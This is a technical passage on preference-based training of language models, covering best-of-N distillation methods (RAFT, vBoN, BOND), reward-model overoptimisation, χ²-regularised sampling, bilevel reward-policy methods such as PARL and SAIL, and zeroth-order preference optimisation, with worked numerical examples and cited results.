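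The simplest way to train a policy with best-of-N selection is supervised training on the winning responses, which developers often call rejection sampling. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) repeats this in rounds. In each round, the current policy writes K responses to each of 2,048 prompts, the reward model picks the best response to each, and the policy trains on these winners for two epochs. At K = 32, each prompt takes the equivalent of 70 forward passes: 32 for generation, 32 for scoring and 6 for training. RLOO would take 192 for the same 32 responses because it trains on all of them. RAFT also runs generation, scoring and training separately, so only one model has to be in memory at a time.

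Dong and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

| Policy | Mean reward | Perplexity | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.772 | 3.781 | |
| PPO, KL weight 0.1 | 2.077 | 4.156 | |
| PPO, KL weight 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.469 | |
| RAFT, K = 8 | 2.143 | 3.921 | 5 |
| RAFT, K = 32 | 2.294 | 4.031 | 7.05 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts good reference text, so lower is better. The fastest PPO run took 8.7 hours. Quadrupling K lengthened RAFT's training by only 41%, because it converged in 10 to 12 rounds instead of 15 to 18. The comparison is not quite even because PPO ran out of memory and had to train a small set of added parameters, while RAFT trained the whole network. In a blind test on 100 prompts, people preferred RAFT's answer 44 times and the answer from PPO with the weaker penalty 32 times, with 24 ties.

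Selecting the best of 32 responses from the starting model raised the mean reward to 3.43. RAFT, which trains the model to imitate selected responses, gained little more than half as much, even after many rounds. Repeated rounds also weaken the limit on how far the policy can move from the starting model, because best-of-K applied to a best-of-K policy is best-of-K². Ten perfect rounds at K = 32 would be equivalent to choosing the best of about $10^{15}$ responses. To limit this movement, RAFT can subtract a KL penalty from the reward before ranking. With K = 8, the strongest penalty tested lowered the mean reward from 2.143 to 2.029.

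### Distilling the whole distribution

Supervised training on winners minimises the forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi)$. This penalises a policy for missing responses that selection would return, but does little to stop it from writing others. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) found that this training gave a poor trade-off between reward and KL divergence. They instead minimise the backward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_N)$, which penalises a policy for writing responses that selection would seldom return. This mainly amounts to maximising the reward $(N-1)\log F(y)$ minus the usual KL penalty, so PPO can be used.

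In this method, vBoN, N is only a setting in a formula, so raising it requires no extra samples. But the developer must estimate $F$ from reference responses to each prompt. A statistical test found no significant difference between estimates from 250 and 600 samples per prompt on any of 5,000 prompts. Even 32 samples, which took ten minutes to generate and score, gave competitive results.

Amini and colleagues compared the methods on generating positive film reviews, and identified the runs that no other trained policy beat on both win rate and KL divergence. Of these runs, 50% came from vBoN, 42% from DPO and 4% from PPO. When they used mean reward instead of win rate, the shares were 50% for vBoN, 10% for DPO and 33% for PPO. On Reddit summaries with N = 100, vBoN clearly beat PPO at low sampling temperatures and matched it at higher ones. Actual best-of-N selection beat every trained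 policy on both tasks.

BOND minimises a weighted sum of the forward and backward divergences, because the backward one alone can make a policy concentrate on too few responses. On news summaries with N = 8, equal weights reduced both divergences. To avoid using a large N, BOND trains the policy to match best-of-2 from an "anchor" policy, makes the new policy the anchor, and repeats. If each match were perfect, ten repetitions would be equivalent to best-of-1,024.

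The practical version, J-BOND, draws two responses from the anchor and one from the policy. It trains on the better anchor response and gives the policy's response a reward of $-\log 16$ if it scores below both anchor responses, or 0 otherwise. A median response scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is $-\log 2$, which is the log of its quantile. J-BOND takes 13 forward passes per prompt, compared with 12 for RLOO with two responses, counted the same way.

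Sessa and colleagues tested J-BOND on Gemma 7B against RLOO at four penalty weights from 0.001 to 1. J-BOND reached a higher reward for a given KL divergence than RLOO did at any of these weights, and it does not require choosing a penalty weight in advance. Google used J-BOND to train the Gemma 1.1 models. The comparison with RLOO used the reward model's scores, though, which are a poor measure of quality once a policy starts to exploit the reward model.

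### Too many samples

Best-of-N picks the answer with the highest score, but wrong answers sometimes score highest, so drawing more samples can lower accuracy. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, with scores that average 1 and have a standard deviation of 1, while the wrong answers' scores average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1.5. If both distributions are normal, best-of-2 is right 60% of the time and best-of-100 only 46%, because wrong answers outnumber correct ones above a score of 3. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses best-of-N as a competition between the upper tails of the two score distributions, and derives a rule for when to stop sampling that needs only the scores.

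Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect with a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, selected responses with those, and scored the winners with the large model. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_{\text{o}}\, d)$$

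where $\alpha$ and $\beta_{\text{o}}$ are fitted constants. The reward peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta_{\text{o}})$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta_{\text{o}} = 0.25$, for instance, the peak is a gain of 1 at about N = 150, and at N = 60,000 the gain is down to 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. PPO also over-optimised, but at larger KL divergences, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not suit the other.

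More comparisons postpone the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The highest true reward grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, although $\log M$ fitted almost as well for their smallest reward model. Under the $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 makes the gain about 40% larger. In their theory, a useful KL divergence is at most about $\log M$. The divergence of best-of-N is about $\log N$, so N should grow no faster than the number of comparisons. The exact exponential policy, approximated on the same responses, followed the same law, so the limit comes from the reward model and not from selection.

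### When best-of-N is optimal

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study how good the selected response can be when the reward model has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ on reference responses. Best-of-N multiplies the probability of any response by at most N, so the reward model's average error on selected responses is at most $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$. This bound grows with N, but a larger N also makes the sample more likely to include a good response.

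The number of samples this takes depends on how well the reference policy covers some better policy $\pi^*$. Average coverage, $C$, is the mean of $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ under $\pi^*$, as in the χPO guarantee. Uniform coverage, $C_\infty$, is the largest value of that ratio, and it can be much larger than $C$. Suppose $\pi^*$ gives a probability of 0.001 to a response that the reference policy writes once in a million times, and otherwise resembles the reference. Then $C_\infty$ is 1,000 but $C$ is only about 2.

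The table shows how far each method may fall short of $\pi^*$, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The last column uses this example with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and rewards between 0 and $R = 1$.

| Method | Coverage assumed | Responses | Shortfall | Example: responses, shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, best choice of N | Average | $(RC/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$ | $(RC\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$ | 34, 0.058 |
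| Best-of-N, best choice of N | Uniform | $C_\infty$ | $\sqrt{C_\infty \varepsilon^2}$ | 1,000, 0.316 |
| χ²-regularised rejection sampling | Average | $R\sqrt{C}/\varepsilon$ | $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ | 141, 0.014 |

No method can guarantee a shortfall of a smaller order than $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. Best-of-N reaches this rate when uniform coverage is about as good as average coverage. Huang and colleagues prove that Best-of-N cannot avoid a slower rate with only average coverage, even with the best choice of N.

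Their remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the choice of the top score with a random one. It targets the policy that is optimal under a χ² penalty alone, without the KL term that χPO also needs:

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \max\left(0,\ \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward model's score, and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The algorithm estimates $\lambda$ from N responses. It then goes through responses one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to the second factor. In the three-response example with $\beta = 1$, $\lambda$ is −0.3, and the second factor is 0.3 for A, 1.3 for B and 2.3 for C. Dividing these by the largest gives acceptance probabilities of 13%, 57% and 100%. The algorithm accepts a response after 2.3 draws on average, and the accepted response is A, B or C with probabilities 0.15, 0.39 and 0.46.

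The number of draws needed grows only as $R/\beta$, whereas sampling from the KL-regularised optimum in the same way can take $\exp(R/\beta)$ draws. Once N is large enough, more samples no longer weaken the guarantee, because $\beta$ rather than N determines how cautious the method is. But the best $\beta$ depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which developers don't know.

In experiments with Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 responses per prompt, the χ² method's advantage over best-of-N depended on the reward model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-N with the weakest reward model was 5.6% less accurate than the reference policy, while the χ² method was 0.9% more accurate. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N gained 13.1% and the χ² method 12.4%. Most differences on the other tests were within the margin of error. Huang and colleagues tuned $\beta$ but not N, which favours their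 method. They suspect that best-of-N did well because answers were either right or wrong, in which case the two kinds of coverage are equal for the best policy.

The ranking also depends on the measure of success. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) evaluates policies by win rate instead of mean reward. By that measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal, and the χ² method is provably suboptimal.

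## Bilevel methods: updating reward and policy together without solving the inner problem

Best-of-N selection and most of the other methods so far take the reward model as given. But over repeated rounds of RLHF, the reward model learns from comparisons of the policy's responses, and that policy was trained with an earlier version of the reward model. Bilevel methods treat the two as one problem and account for how a change in the reward changes the responses that people will compare next.

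An exact reward update requires fully solving the inner problem and inverting an enormous matrix. Researchers first eliminated the need for the matrix, then the need to solve the inner problem before each update. For single-response tasks such as chat, the closed form behind DPO eliminates both.

### A reward that shapes its own training data

Suppose the reward model in the three-response example wrongly gives C, the best response, a reward of 0 instead of 2. The best policy for these rewards generates C only 13% of the time, so 25% of the pairs that people compare include C, versus 78% with the correct rewards. The error therefore greatly reduces the number of comparisons that could correct it.

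Write $\phi$ for the reward model's parameters and $\theta$ for the policy's. The reward model should predict people's choices between responses from the policy that it induces:

$$\min_\phi\; L\big(\phi, \theta^*(\phi)\big), \qquad L(\phi,\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2 \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

$$\text{where}\quad \theta^*(\phi) = \arg\max_\theta\; J(\phi,\theta), \qquad J(\phi,\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

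This is a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem that depends on the solution of another. The upper level fits the reward, and the lower level is the inner problem. *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) proposed this formulation for RLHF, without the KL penalty. Ordinary RLHF alternates between the levels and treats the latest comparisons as fixed data each time it refits the reward. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that this gives the reward model the wrong objective.

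### The hypergradient and its inverse Hessian

Changing $\phi$ affects the upper-level loss directly, through the predictions, and indirectly, through the policy. The total derivative, or hypergradient, has a term for each:

$$\frac{dL}{d\phi} = \nabla_\phi L + \left(\frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\theta L$$

The difficult part is $d\theta^*/d\phi$, which measures how the best policy responds to a change in the reward. At the best policy the gradient of the lower-level objective is zero, whatever the reward:

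$$\nabla_\theta J\big(\phi, \theta^*(\phi)\big) = 0$$

Differentiating this equation with respect to $\phi$ gives

$$\nabla^2_{\theta\phi} J + \nabla^2_{\theta\theta} J\; \frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi} = -\big(\nabla^2_{\theta\theta} J\big)^{-1}\, \nabla^2_{\theta\phi} J$$

The Hessian $\nabla^2_{\theta\theta} J$ holds the second derivatives for every pair of policy parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it has $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries, as many as the matrix that REBEL avoids inverting. The formula also holds only at $\theta^*(\phi)$, so using it means solving the inner problem at every reward update.

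PARL's algorithm approximates $\theta^*(\phi)$ with $K$ policy-gradient steps, evaluates the hypergradient formula there and takes one step on the reward. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the average squared size of the hypergradient over $T$ reward updates falls in proportion to $1/T$. However, $T$ counts only the reward updates, and $K$ grows during training. If $K = t$ at reward update $t$, 1,000 reward updates require about 500,000 policy updates. The proof also assumes that the best policy is unique and that the algorithm can compute all the derivatives exactly, without sampling.

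PARL was tested on simulated robots, using preferences generated from a known reward with some deliberate mistakes added. On a walking task and two manipulation tasks, it needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier preference-based methods, averaged over five random seeds. After 500,000 environment steps, the robot trained with PARL could open a door, while the one trained with PEBBLE, a baseline, got stuck. The control networks for such tasks are far smaller than language models.

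### A penalty in place of the optimality condition

The Hessian enters because the derivation differentiates the condition that the policy is optimal. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, replace that condition with a penalty for being suboptimal. For a general upper-level loss $f$, they minimise over both sets of parameters

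$$f(\phi,\theta) + \lambda\Big[\max_{\theta'} J(\phi,\theta') - J(\phi,\theta)\Big]$$

The bracket is the policy's shortfall from the best possible score under the current reward, so it is zero only for an optimal policy. A larger $\lambda$ forces a smaller shortfall, and guaranteeing a shortfall of at most $\delta$ at the solution requires $\lambda$ on the order of $1/\delta$. Shen and colleagues analyse a second penalty, which scores the policy's action in each state by the long-run reward that would follow under optimal play. This penalty requires $\lambda$ only on the order of $1/\sqrt{\delta}$.

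The gradient of the first penalty needs no second derivatives. If a parameter adds a little reward to a response, the best achievable score rises in proportion to how often the best policy writes that response. The re-optimisation of the policy has no first-order effect, because the policy was already at its maximum. Hence

$$\nabla_\phi \Big[\max_{\theta'} J(\phi,\theta') - J(\phi,\theta)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\theta^*}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big]$$

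A developer can estimate both averages by sampling from the two policies and differentiating the reward model in the usual way.

The algorithm still has to find a nearly optimal policy before each update. In theory this adds little computation, because for a regularised problem with finitely many states, the number of inner steps grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. Reaching a squared gradient of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\lambda/\varepsilon$ outer updates, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a language model, each outer update would require a policy-training run.

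Shen and colleagues tested the method on three Atari games, with preferences derived from the game score. On Seaquest, it matched the final score of the standard alternating method and trained more stably. On BeamRider and Ms. Pac-Man, it scored higher than the alternating method and about as high as an agent trained on the true score.

### A hypergradient from two policies

The penalty also gives an estimate of the hypergradient itself. Let $w = 1/\lambda$, and let $\pi_w$ be the policy that minimises the penalised objective for the current $\phi$. Equivalently, $\pi_w$ maximises $J - wf$, so it differs from the best policy $\pi^*$ by a small push towards the upper-level goal. The estimate is

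$$\nabla_\phi f + \frac{1}{w}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_w}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi\big]\Big)$$

and its error shrinks in proportion to $w$.

Suppose the only adjustable parameter in the three-response example is C's reward, currently 2, and the upper-level goal is to make the policy answer B as often as possible, so $f = -\pi(B)$. The exact hypergradient is $\pi^*(B)\,\pi^*(C) = 0.154$, which is positive because raising C's reward lowers B's probability. The two-policy estimate is the difference between C's probabilities under $\pi^*$ and $\pi_w$, divided by $w$.

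| w | C under π* | C under π_w | Estimate | Samples from each policy for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.529 | 0.352 | 0.177 | about 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.529 | 0.513 | 0.158 | about 210,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.155 | about 21 million |

As $w$ falls, the bias disappears, but the two policies become nearly identical, and dividing by $w$ magnifies the sampling noise in the difference between them. With independent samples, reducing $w$ by a factor of ten requires a hundred times as many samples to keep the noise at the same level. This trade-off is the main drawback of avoiding the Hessian.

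### One loop at several speeds

Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, remove the inner loop. Their algorithm keeps running approximations of $\pi^*$ and $\pi_w$, each with its own value function, and updates everything in every iteration:

1. Each policy takes one action in its own copy of the environment.
2. The reward parameters take a small step along the two-policy estimate.
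3. Both policies take a larger policy-gradient step, and one of them also gets the push from the upper-level loss.
4. Both value functions move towards the observed rewards.

The reward has to change slowly enough that the policies stay nearly optimal for it, even though the algorithm doesn't solve for the optimal policies each time the reward changes. The algorithm also lowers $w$ over time to remove the bias of the penalty.

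The method handles two versions of the lower-level problem. The regularised version adds a bonus, with fixed weight $\tau$, for policies that spread their choices over many actions. The original version has no bonus, so many policies may be optimal, and a small change in the reward can change the best policy abruptly. To solve the original version, the algorithm starts with a bonus and slowly reduces $\tau$ to zero, so that the solution approaches the most random of the optimal policies. The table shows the schedules that Zeng and colleagues use in their proofs.

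| Quantity | Regularised problem | After a million iterations | Original problem | After a million iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step size, values and policies | $k^{-1/2}$ | 1/1,000 of initial value | $k^{-1/2}$ | 1/1,000 of initial value |
| Step size, reward | $k^{-2/3}$ | 1/10,000 | $k^{-9/10}$ | 1/251,000 |
| Penalty setting $w$ | $k^{-1/6}$ | 1/10 | $k^{-3/20}$ | 1/8 |
| Bonus $\tau$ | constant | unchanged | $k^{-1/20}$ | 1/2 |

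In the original problem, the bonus takes a million iterations to halve. If it fell faster, the lower-level problem would lose its well-behaved shape before the policies could adapt, so the reward must also change extremely slowly.

### From ε⁻³ to ε⁻¹⁰

Zeng and colleagues measure progress by the squared norm of the hypergradient at the best iteration so far. After $k$ iterations, this is at most of order $k^{-1/3}$ for the regularised problem and $k^{-1/10}$ for the original one, ignoring logarithms. Reaching $\varepsilon$ therefore takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3}$ or $\varepsilon^{-10}$ samples, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the number of samples by 8 or 1,024. If $\varepsilon$ were the norm itself rather than its square, the exponents would be 6 and 20. A small hypergradient means only that the reward is near a stationary point, which may not be the best solution.

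For RLHF on language models, the better rate is the relevant one. The KL penalty is a deliberate part of the objective, and it works like the bonus in the regularised problem, because

$$r - \beta \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} = \big(r + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) - \beta \log \pi$$

The last term is the bonus for randomness, with $\tau = \beta$, and the rest is a reward with a fixed adjustment. The $\varepsilon^{-10}$ result matters when developers want no penalty.

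The $\varepsilon^{-3}$ rate matches the best earlier result for a penalty method with an inner loop. A developer can also stop the single-loop method at any time, whereas the nested methods need a target accuracy in advance to set the number of inner steps.

Both proofs assume that there are finitely many states and actions and that the Hessian is invertible at every policy, although the algorithm never computes the Hessian. Taken literally, the second assumption cannot hold for the policies in the analysis, which have one logit per action in each state. Adding the same number to all the logits in a state leaves the policy unchanged, so the Hessian is always singular. Fixing one logit per state would remove this problem, but invertibility at every policy would still be a strong assumption.

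Zeng and colleagues' first experiment used a 10 × 10 grid in which the lower-level agent tries to reach a goal square and the upper level decides where to put it. The upper-level loss penalises goals far from the centre but gives a larger bonus for policies that move down and right, so the best place for the goal is the bottom-right corner. The single-loop algorithm found this corner and did better than a version with an inner loop, versions with a fixed $\tau$, and a method that estimates $d\theta^*/d\phi$ by re-solving the problem for slightly different goals.

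The simplest baseline, Partial SGD, alternates small updates of reward and policy but leaves out the indirect term of the hypergradient. It failed on the grid because the goal's position directly affects the loss only through its distance from the centre, so Partial SGD moves the goal to the centre. The direct term is much more useful in preference learning, where it is the ordinary gradient for fitting a reward model. The next section covers a large-scale test of alternating updates.

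The second experiment trained a language model to write happy tweets. Both the language model and the reward model were four-layer transformers, and a rule-based sentiment analyser simulated the human preferences. The single-loop algorithm produced more positive text than Partial SGD, standard RLHF and the re-solving method. The result is weak evidence about real RLHF because the models were tiny, the regularisation weight was zero and the only measure was the same sentiment score that generated the preferences.

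Memory could also be a problem at full scale. Training two policies, two value networks and a reward model, all of the same size, requires storing 20 numbers per parameter, compared with 10 for PPO. The single loop saves inner iterations, but each of its iterations needs more memory.

### Using the closed form of the best policy

Both the Hessian and the penalty are ways to find out how the best policy responds to the reward. For a regularised problem, the exponential formula already gives the answer. In the single-response case, taking the logarithm of the optimal policy and differentiating gives

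$$\nabla_\phi \log \pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi^*}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y')\big]\Big)$$

The normalising constant is now an average, which sampling can estimate. In the example with the adjustable reward for C, this formula gives the exact hypergradient of 0.154 without dividing by a small $w$. Reaching a standard error of 10% takes about 130 samples from one policy, instead of 210,000 from each of two policies.

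*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) extends the idea to sequential tasks and to policy networks of limited size. In a sequential task, the optimal policy chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $\exp(Q/\tau)$ (a Boltzmann policy), where $Q$ is the expected future reward after an action, including the bonus for randomness. The two terms in the equation above then become long-run sums of $\nabla_\phi r_\phi$, which the algorithm learns the same way as a value function.

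Their method, published in July 2026, reaches a squared hypergradient of $\varepsilon$ with about $\varepsilon^{-1}$ reward updates and $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples in total, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving $\varepsilon$ takes 4 times as many samples instead of 8. Like the earlier nested methods, it has an inner loop, but the number of policy steps in each loop grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$.

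The guarantee has an error floor. If the policy network cannot represent the Boltzmann policy exactly, or the value network cannot represent $Q$, the hypergradient stays above zero by an amount that depends on the mismatch, no matter how many samples the developer collects. The proof also requires that the lower-level gradient is large whenever the policy is far from optimal, and that the best policy changes smoothly near each reward the algorithm visits. Unlike PARL's proof, it does not require a unique best policy.

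| Method | Second derivatives | Inner loop | Reward updates | Total samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues (PARL) | Yes | Yes | $\varepsilon^{-1}$ | Not analysed |
| Shen and colleagues | No | Yes | $\lambda\,\varepsilon^{-1}$ | Not analysed |
| Zeng and colleagues, regularised | No | No | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ |
| Zeng and colleagues, original problem | No | No | $\varepsilon^{-10}$ | $\varepsilon^{-10}$ |
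| Saxena and colleagues | No | Yes | $\varepsilon^{-1}$ | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ |

The assumptions differ from row to row, so a better exponent does not guarantee faster training. Saxena and colleagues support their method with proofs and report no experiments in the main text. The exponents also don't account for the size of the method's learned sums, which have one component for every parameter of the reward model. A reward model with a billion parameters would therefore need a value network with a billion outputs. Chat training avoids this problem if it treats the whole response as one action, because the sums then reduce to the gradient of a single reward.

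### SAIL: two levels become one

Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, take the closed form one step further. Several of them had worked on PARL, and they warn that approximations of its hypergradient "can be arbitrarily bad". Instead of differentiating the best policy with respect to the reward, they eliminate the reward. As in DPO, they replace it with the implied reward $\hat r_\theta = \beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The policy is then optimal for its own implied reward by construction, so the lower-level problem disappears:

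$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2 \sim \pi_\theta}\big[F_\theta\big], \qquad F_\theta = \log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Shen and colleagues noted the same connection. The only difference from the DPO objective is that the responses come from the policy in training, so $\theta$ appears in the sampling distribution as well as in the loss. The product rule gives a term for each:

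$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta F_\theta\big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[F_\theta\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_w|x) + \nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the DPO gradient on fresh responses, and online DPO uses only this term. The second is a REINFORCE gradient with $F_\theta$ as the reward for having sampled the pair. This second term requires hardly any extra computation, because training already computes both log-probabilities.

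SAIL can also run without new human labels. It uses the policy's implied rewards to predict which of two responses people would prefer, samples labels from those predictions, and mixes the self-labelled pairs with the original data. This adds a third term to the gradient, which accounts for how the labels change with the policy. On self-labelled pairs, the objective is highest when the predictions are confident, whether or not they are correct, so only the human data keep the labels consistent with people's preferences.

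Ding and colleagues first compared three versions with offline DPO, using a 0.5-billion-parameter model and a dataset about safe and helpful answers. GPT-4 judged each model's responses against the preferred responses in the dataset.

| Version | Gain in win rate over DPO, points | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset responses, self-labelled | 3.9 | 12% |
| Some new responses, self-labelled | 11.6 | 86% |
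| Some new responses, labelled by a reward model | 11.4 | 189% |

In the last two versions, new responses made up 30% of the training mixture. Generating them adds about 8% to the work, using the same count of forward passes as for online DPO. The measured increase was much larger, at 86%, because generation is slow for the amount of arithmetic it involves. The reward model had 7 billion parameters, 14 times as many as the policy, which helps to explain the last row.

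Ding and colleagues then trained two larger models on UltraFeedback with the settings from these runs. MT-Bench is a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10.

| Training | Phi-3 3.8B, win rate | Llama 3 8B, win rate | Phi-3, MT-Bench | Llama 3, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 34.0% | 8.26 | 8.10 |
| Offline DPO | 34.2% | 39.1% | 8.44 | 8.05 |
| SAIL, dataset responses, self-labelled | 40.9% | 36.4% | 8.15 | 8.08 |
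| SAIL, new responses, self-labelled | 46.7% | 50.4% | 8.55 | 8.33 |
| SAIL, new responses, reward model | 42.3% | 47.2% | 8.37 | 8.61 |

The two versions with fresh responses beat offline DPO by 8 to 13 points in win rate. Online DPO also beats offline DPO by a wide margin, but Ding and colleagues left it out of the comparison because of its training time. So the results do not show whether the new gradient terms helped beyond the effect of fresh responses.

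Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested SAIL on newer models as a baseline in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*. The reward model that labelled the training pairs preferred SAIL's responses to the starting model's 61.7% of the time for Qwen3-0.6B and 67.2% for Qwen3-8B. The improvement was much smaller when judged by GPT-4, which took no part in training. The share of responses GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's chosen ones rose from 5.9% to 7.8% for the smaller model and from 24.6% to 25.0% for the larger. Wu and colleagues reached 28.9% with the larger model by ranking four responses at a time and allowing for errors in the ranking.

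They also prove that this kind of training converges. For policies whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of fixed features, it takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples to reach an approximate stationary point. Their $\varepsilon$ measures the squared gradient of a smoothed version of the objective, so this rate can't be compared directly with those above.

### Rewarding pairs that are easy to predict

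The sampling term may not improve the policy, even in theory. It raises the probability of response pairs for which the model can confidently predict the preference. Ding and colleagues see this as an advantage because confident predictions come from pairs of very different responses, so the term encourages exploration. But a policy can also produce predictable pairs by generating more bad responses.

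This happens in the three-response example. At the exact RLHF optimum, the implied rewards match the true ones, so the predictions are already correct and the DPO term is zero. The sampling term, however, has derivatives of 0.035, −0.017 and −0.018 with respect to the logits of A, B and C, so it raises the probability of A, the worst response. Comparisons between A and C are the easiest to predict, and the policy seldom generates A at the optimum.

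| Policy | A | B | C | Upper-level loss | RLHF objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF optimum | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.585 | 1.03 |
| A policy that never answers B | 0.38 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.549 | 0.64 |

The second policy has the lower upper-level loss, although it scores worse on the RLHF objective than the untrained reference policy, at 0.70. Part of the loss comes from pairs of identical responses, where either label is equally likely, but leaving those pairs out doesn't change which policy has the lower loss.

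The problem comes from the upper-level objective, so it affects any bilevel method that evaluates a reward only by how well it predicts preferences between its own policy's responses. If the reward model can represent the true rewards and the data cover all responses, ordinary refitting on fixed comparisons has the correct solution, and accounting for the indirect effect moves training away from that solution. The hypergradient is more clearly useful when the upper level measures something the developer wants from the policy, as in the grid experiment. In SAIL, small weights on the extra terms limit the damage. Ding and colleagues found training unstable when the weight was above 0.4.

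### Sequential tasks with random dynamics

SAIL's closed form assumes that the policy fully controls the response, but a robot or an agent in a changing environment controls only its actions. Suppose a safe action always earns a reward of 1, and a risky one earns 2 or 0 with equal probability. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that chooses each action half the time, the best policy also chooses each half the time, because both actions earn 1 on average. Applying the exponential formula to whole outcomes would instead give the risky action a probability of 61%, because the formula multiplies the probability of the lucky outcome by $e^2$, even though the policy can't change the odds of a risky action paying off. DPO has a related problem. It gives the lucky and unlucky outcomes the same implied reward because they follow from the same action, although people clearly prefer the lucky one.

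Zeroth-order methods avoid both the closed form and the reward model. They change the policy slightly at random, ask people whether the change helped, and step accordingly. In one common form, the developer draws a random direction $u$ in parameter space, with an independent normal value for each parameter, and runs two versions of the policy, $\theta + \mu u$ and $\theta - \mu u$, where $\mu$ is small. People compare the resulting behaviour. The update is

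$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, s\, u$$

where $s$ is 1 if they prefer the first version and −1 if they prefer the second, and $\eta$ is the step size. The environment's dynamics appear nowhere in the update.

To see why random steps make progress, let $V(\theta)$ be the mean reward of the policy. If $s$ correctly identifies the better version and $\mu$ is small, then $s$ is the sign of $u \cdot \nabla V$, and the average step is

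$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}[s\,u] = \eta\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\; \frac{\nabla V}{\|\nabla V\|}$$

where $\pi$ is the number 3.14 and not a policy. The average step points exactly along the gradient, but each individual step is mostly noise. With $d$ parameters, its length is about $\eta\sqrt{d}$, of which only about $0.8\,\eta$ is progress. If the gradient changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance, and the starting policy is $\Delta$ below the best, choosing the best fixed $\eta$ for $T$ steps gives

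$$\min_{t \le T}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla V(\theta_t)\|\big] \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\pi\, M\, \Delta\, d}{T}}$$

Reducing the squared gradient norm to $\varepsilon$ therefore takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ steps. Exact gradient ascent takes about $1/\varepsilon$, so working without a gradient multiplies the number of steps by about $d$.

### The price in comparisons

This bound assumes that people always identify the better version, but two nearly identical policies win almost equally often. In the three-response example, starting from the reference policy with $\mu = 0.1$ and $u = (-1, 0.5, 1)$ for the three logits gives two versions with mean rewards of 0.766 and 0.635. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response from the better version beats one from the other 52.7% of the time. For one step in one random direction, a majority vote therefore needs about 930 comparisons to pick the better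 version with 95% reliability.

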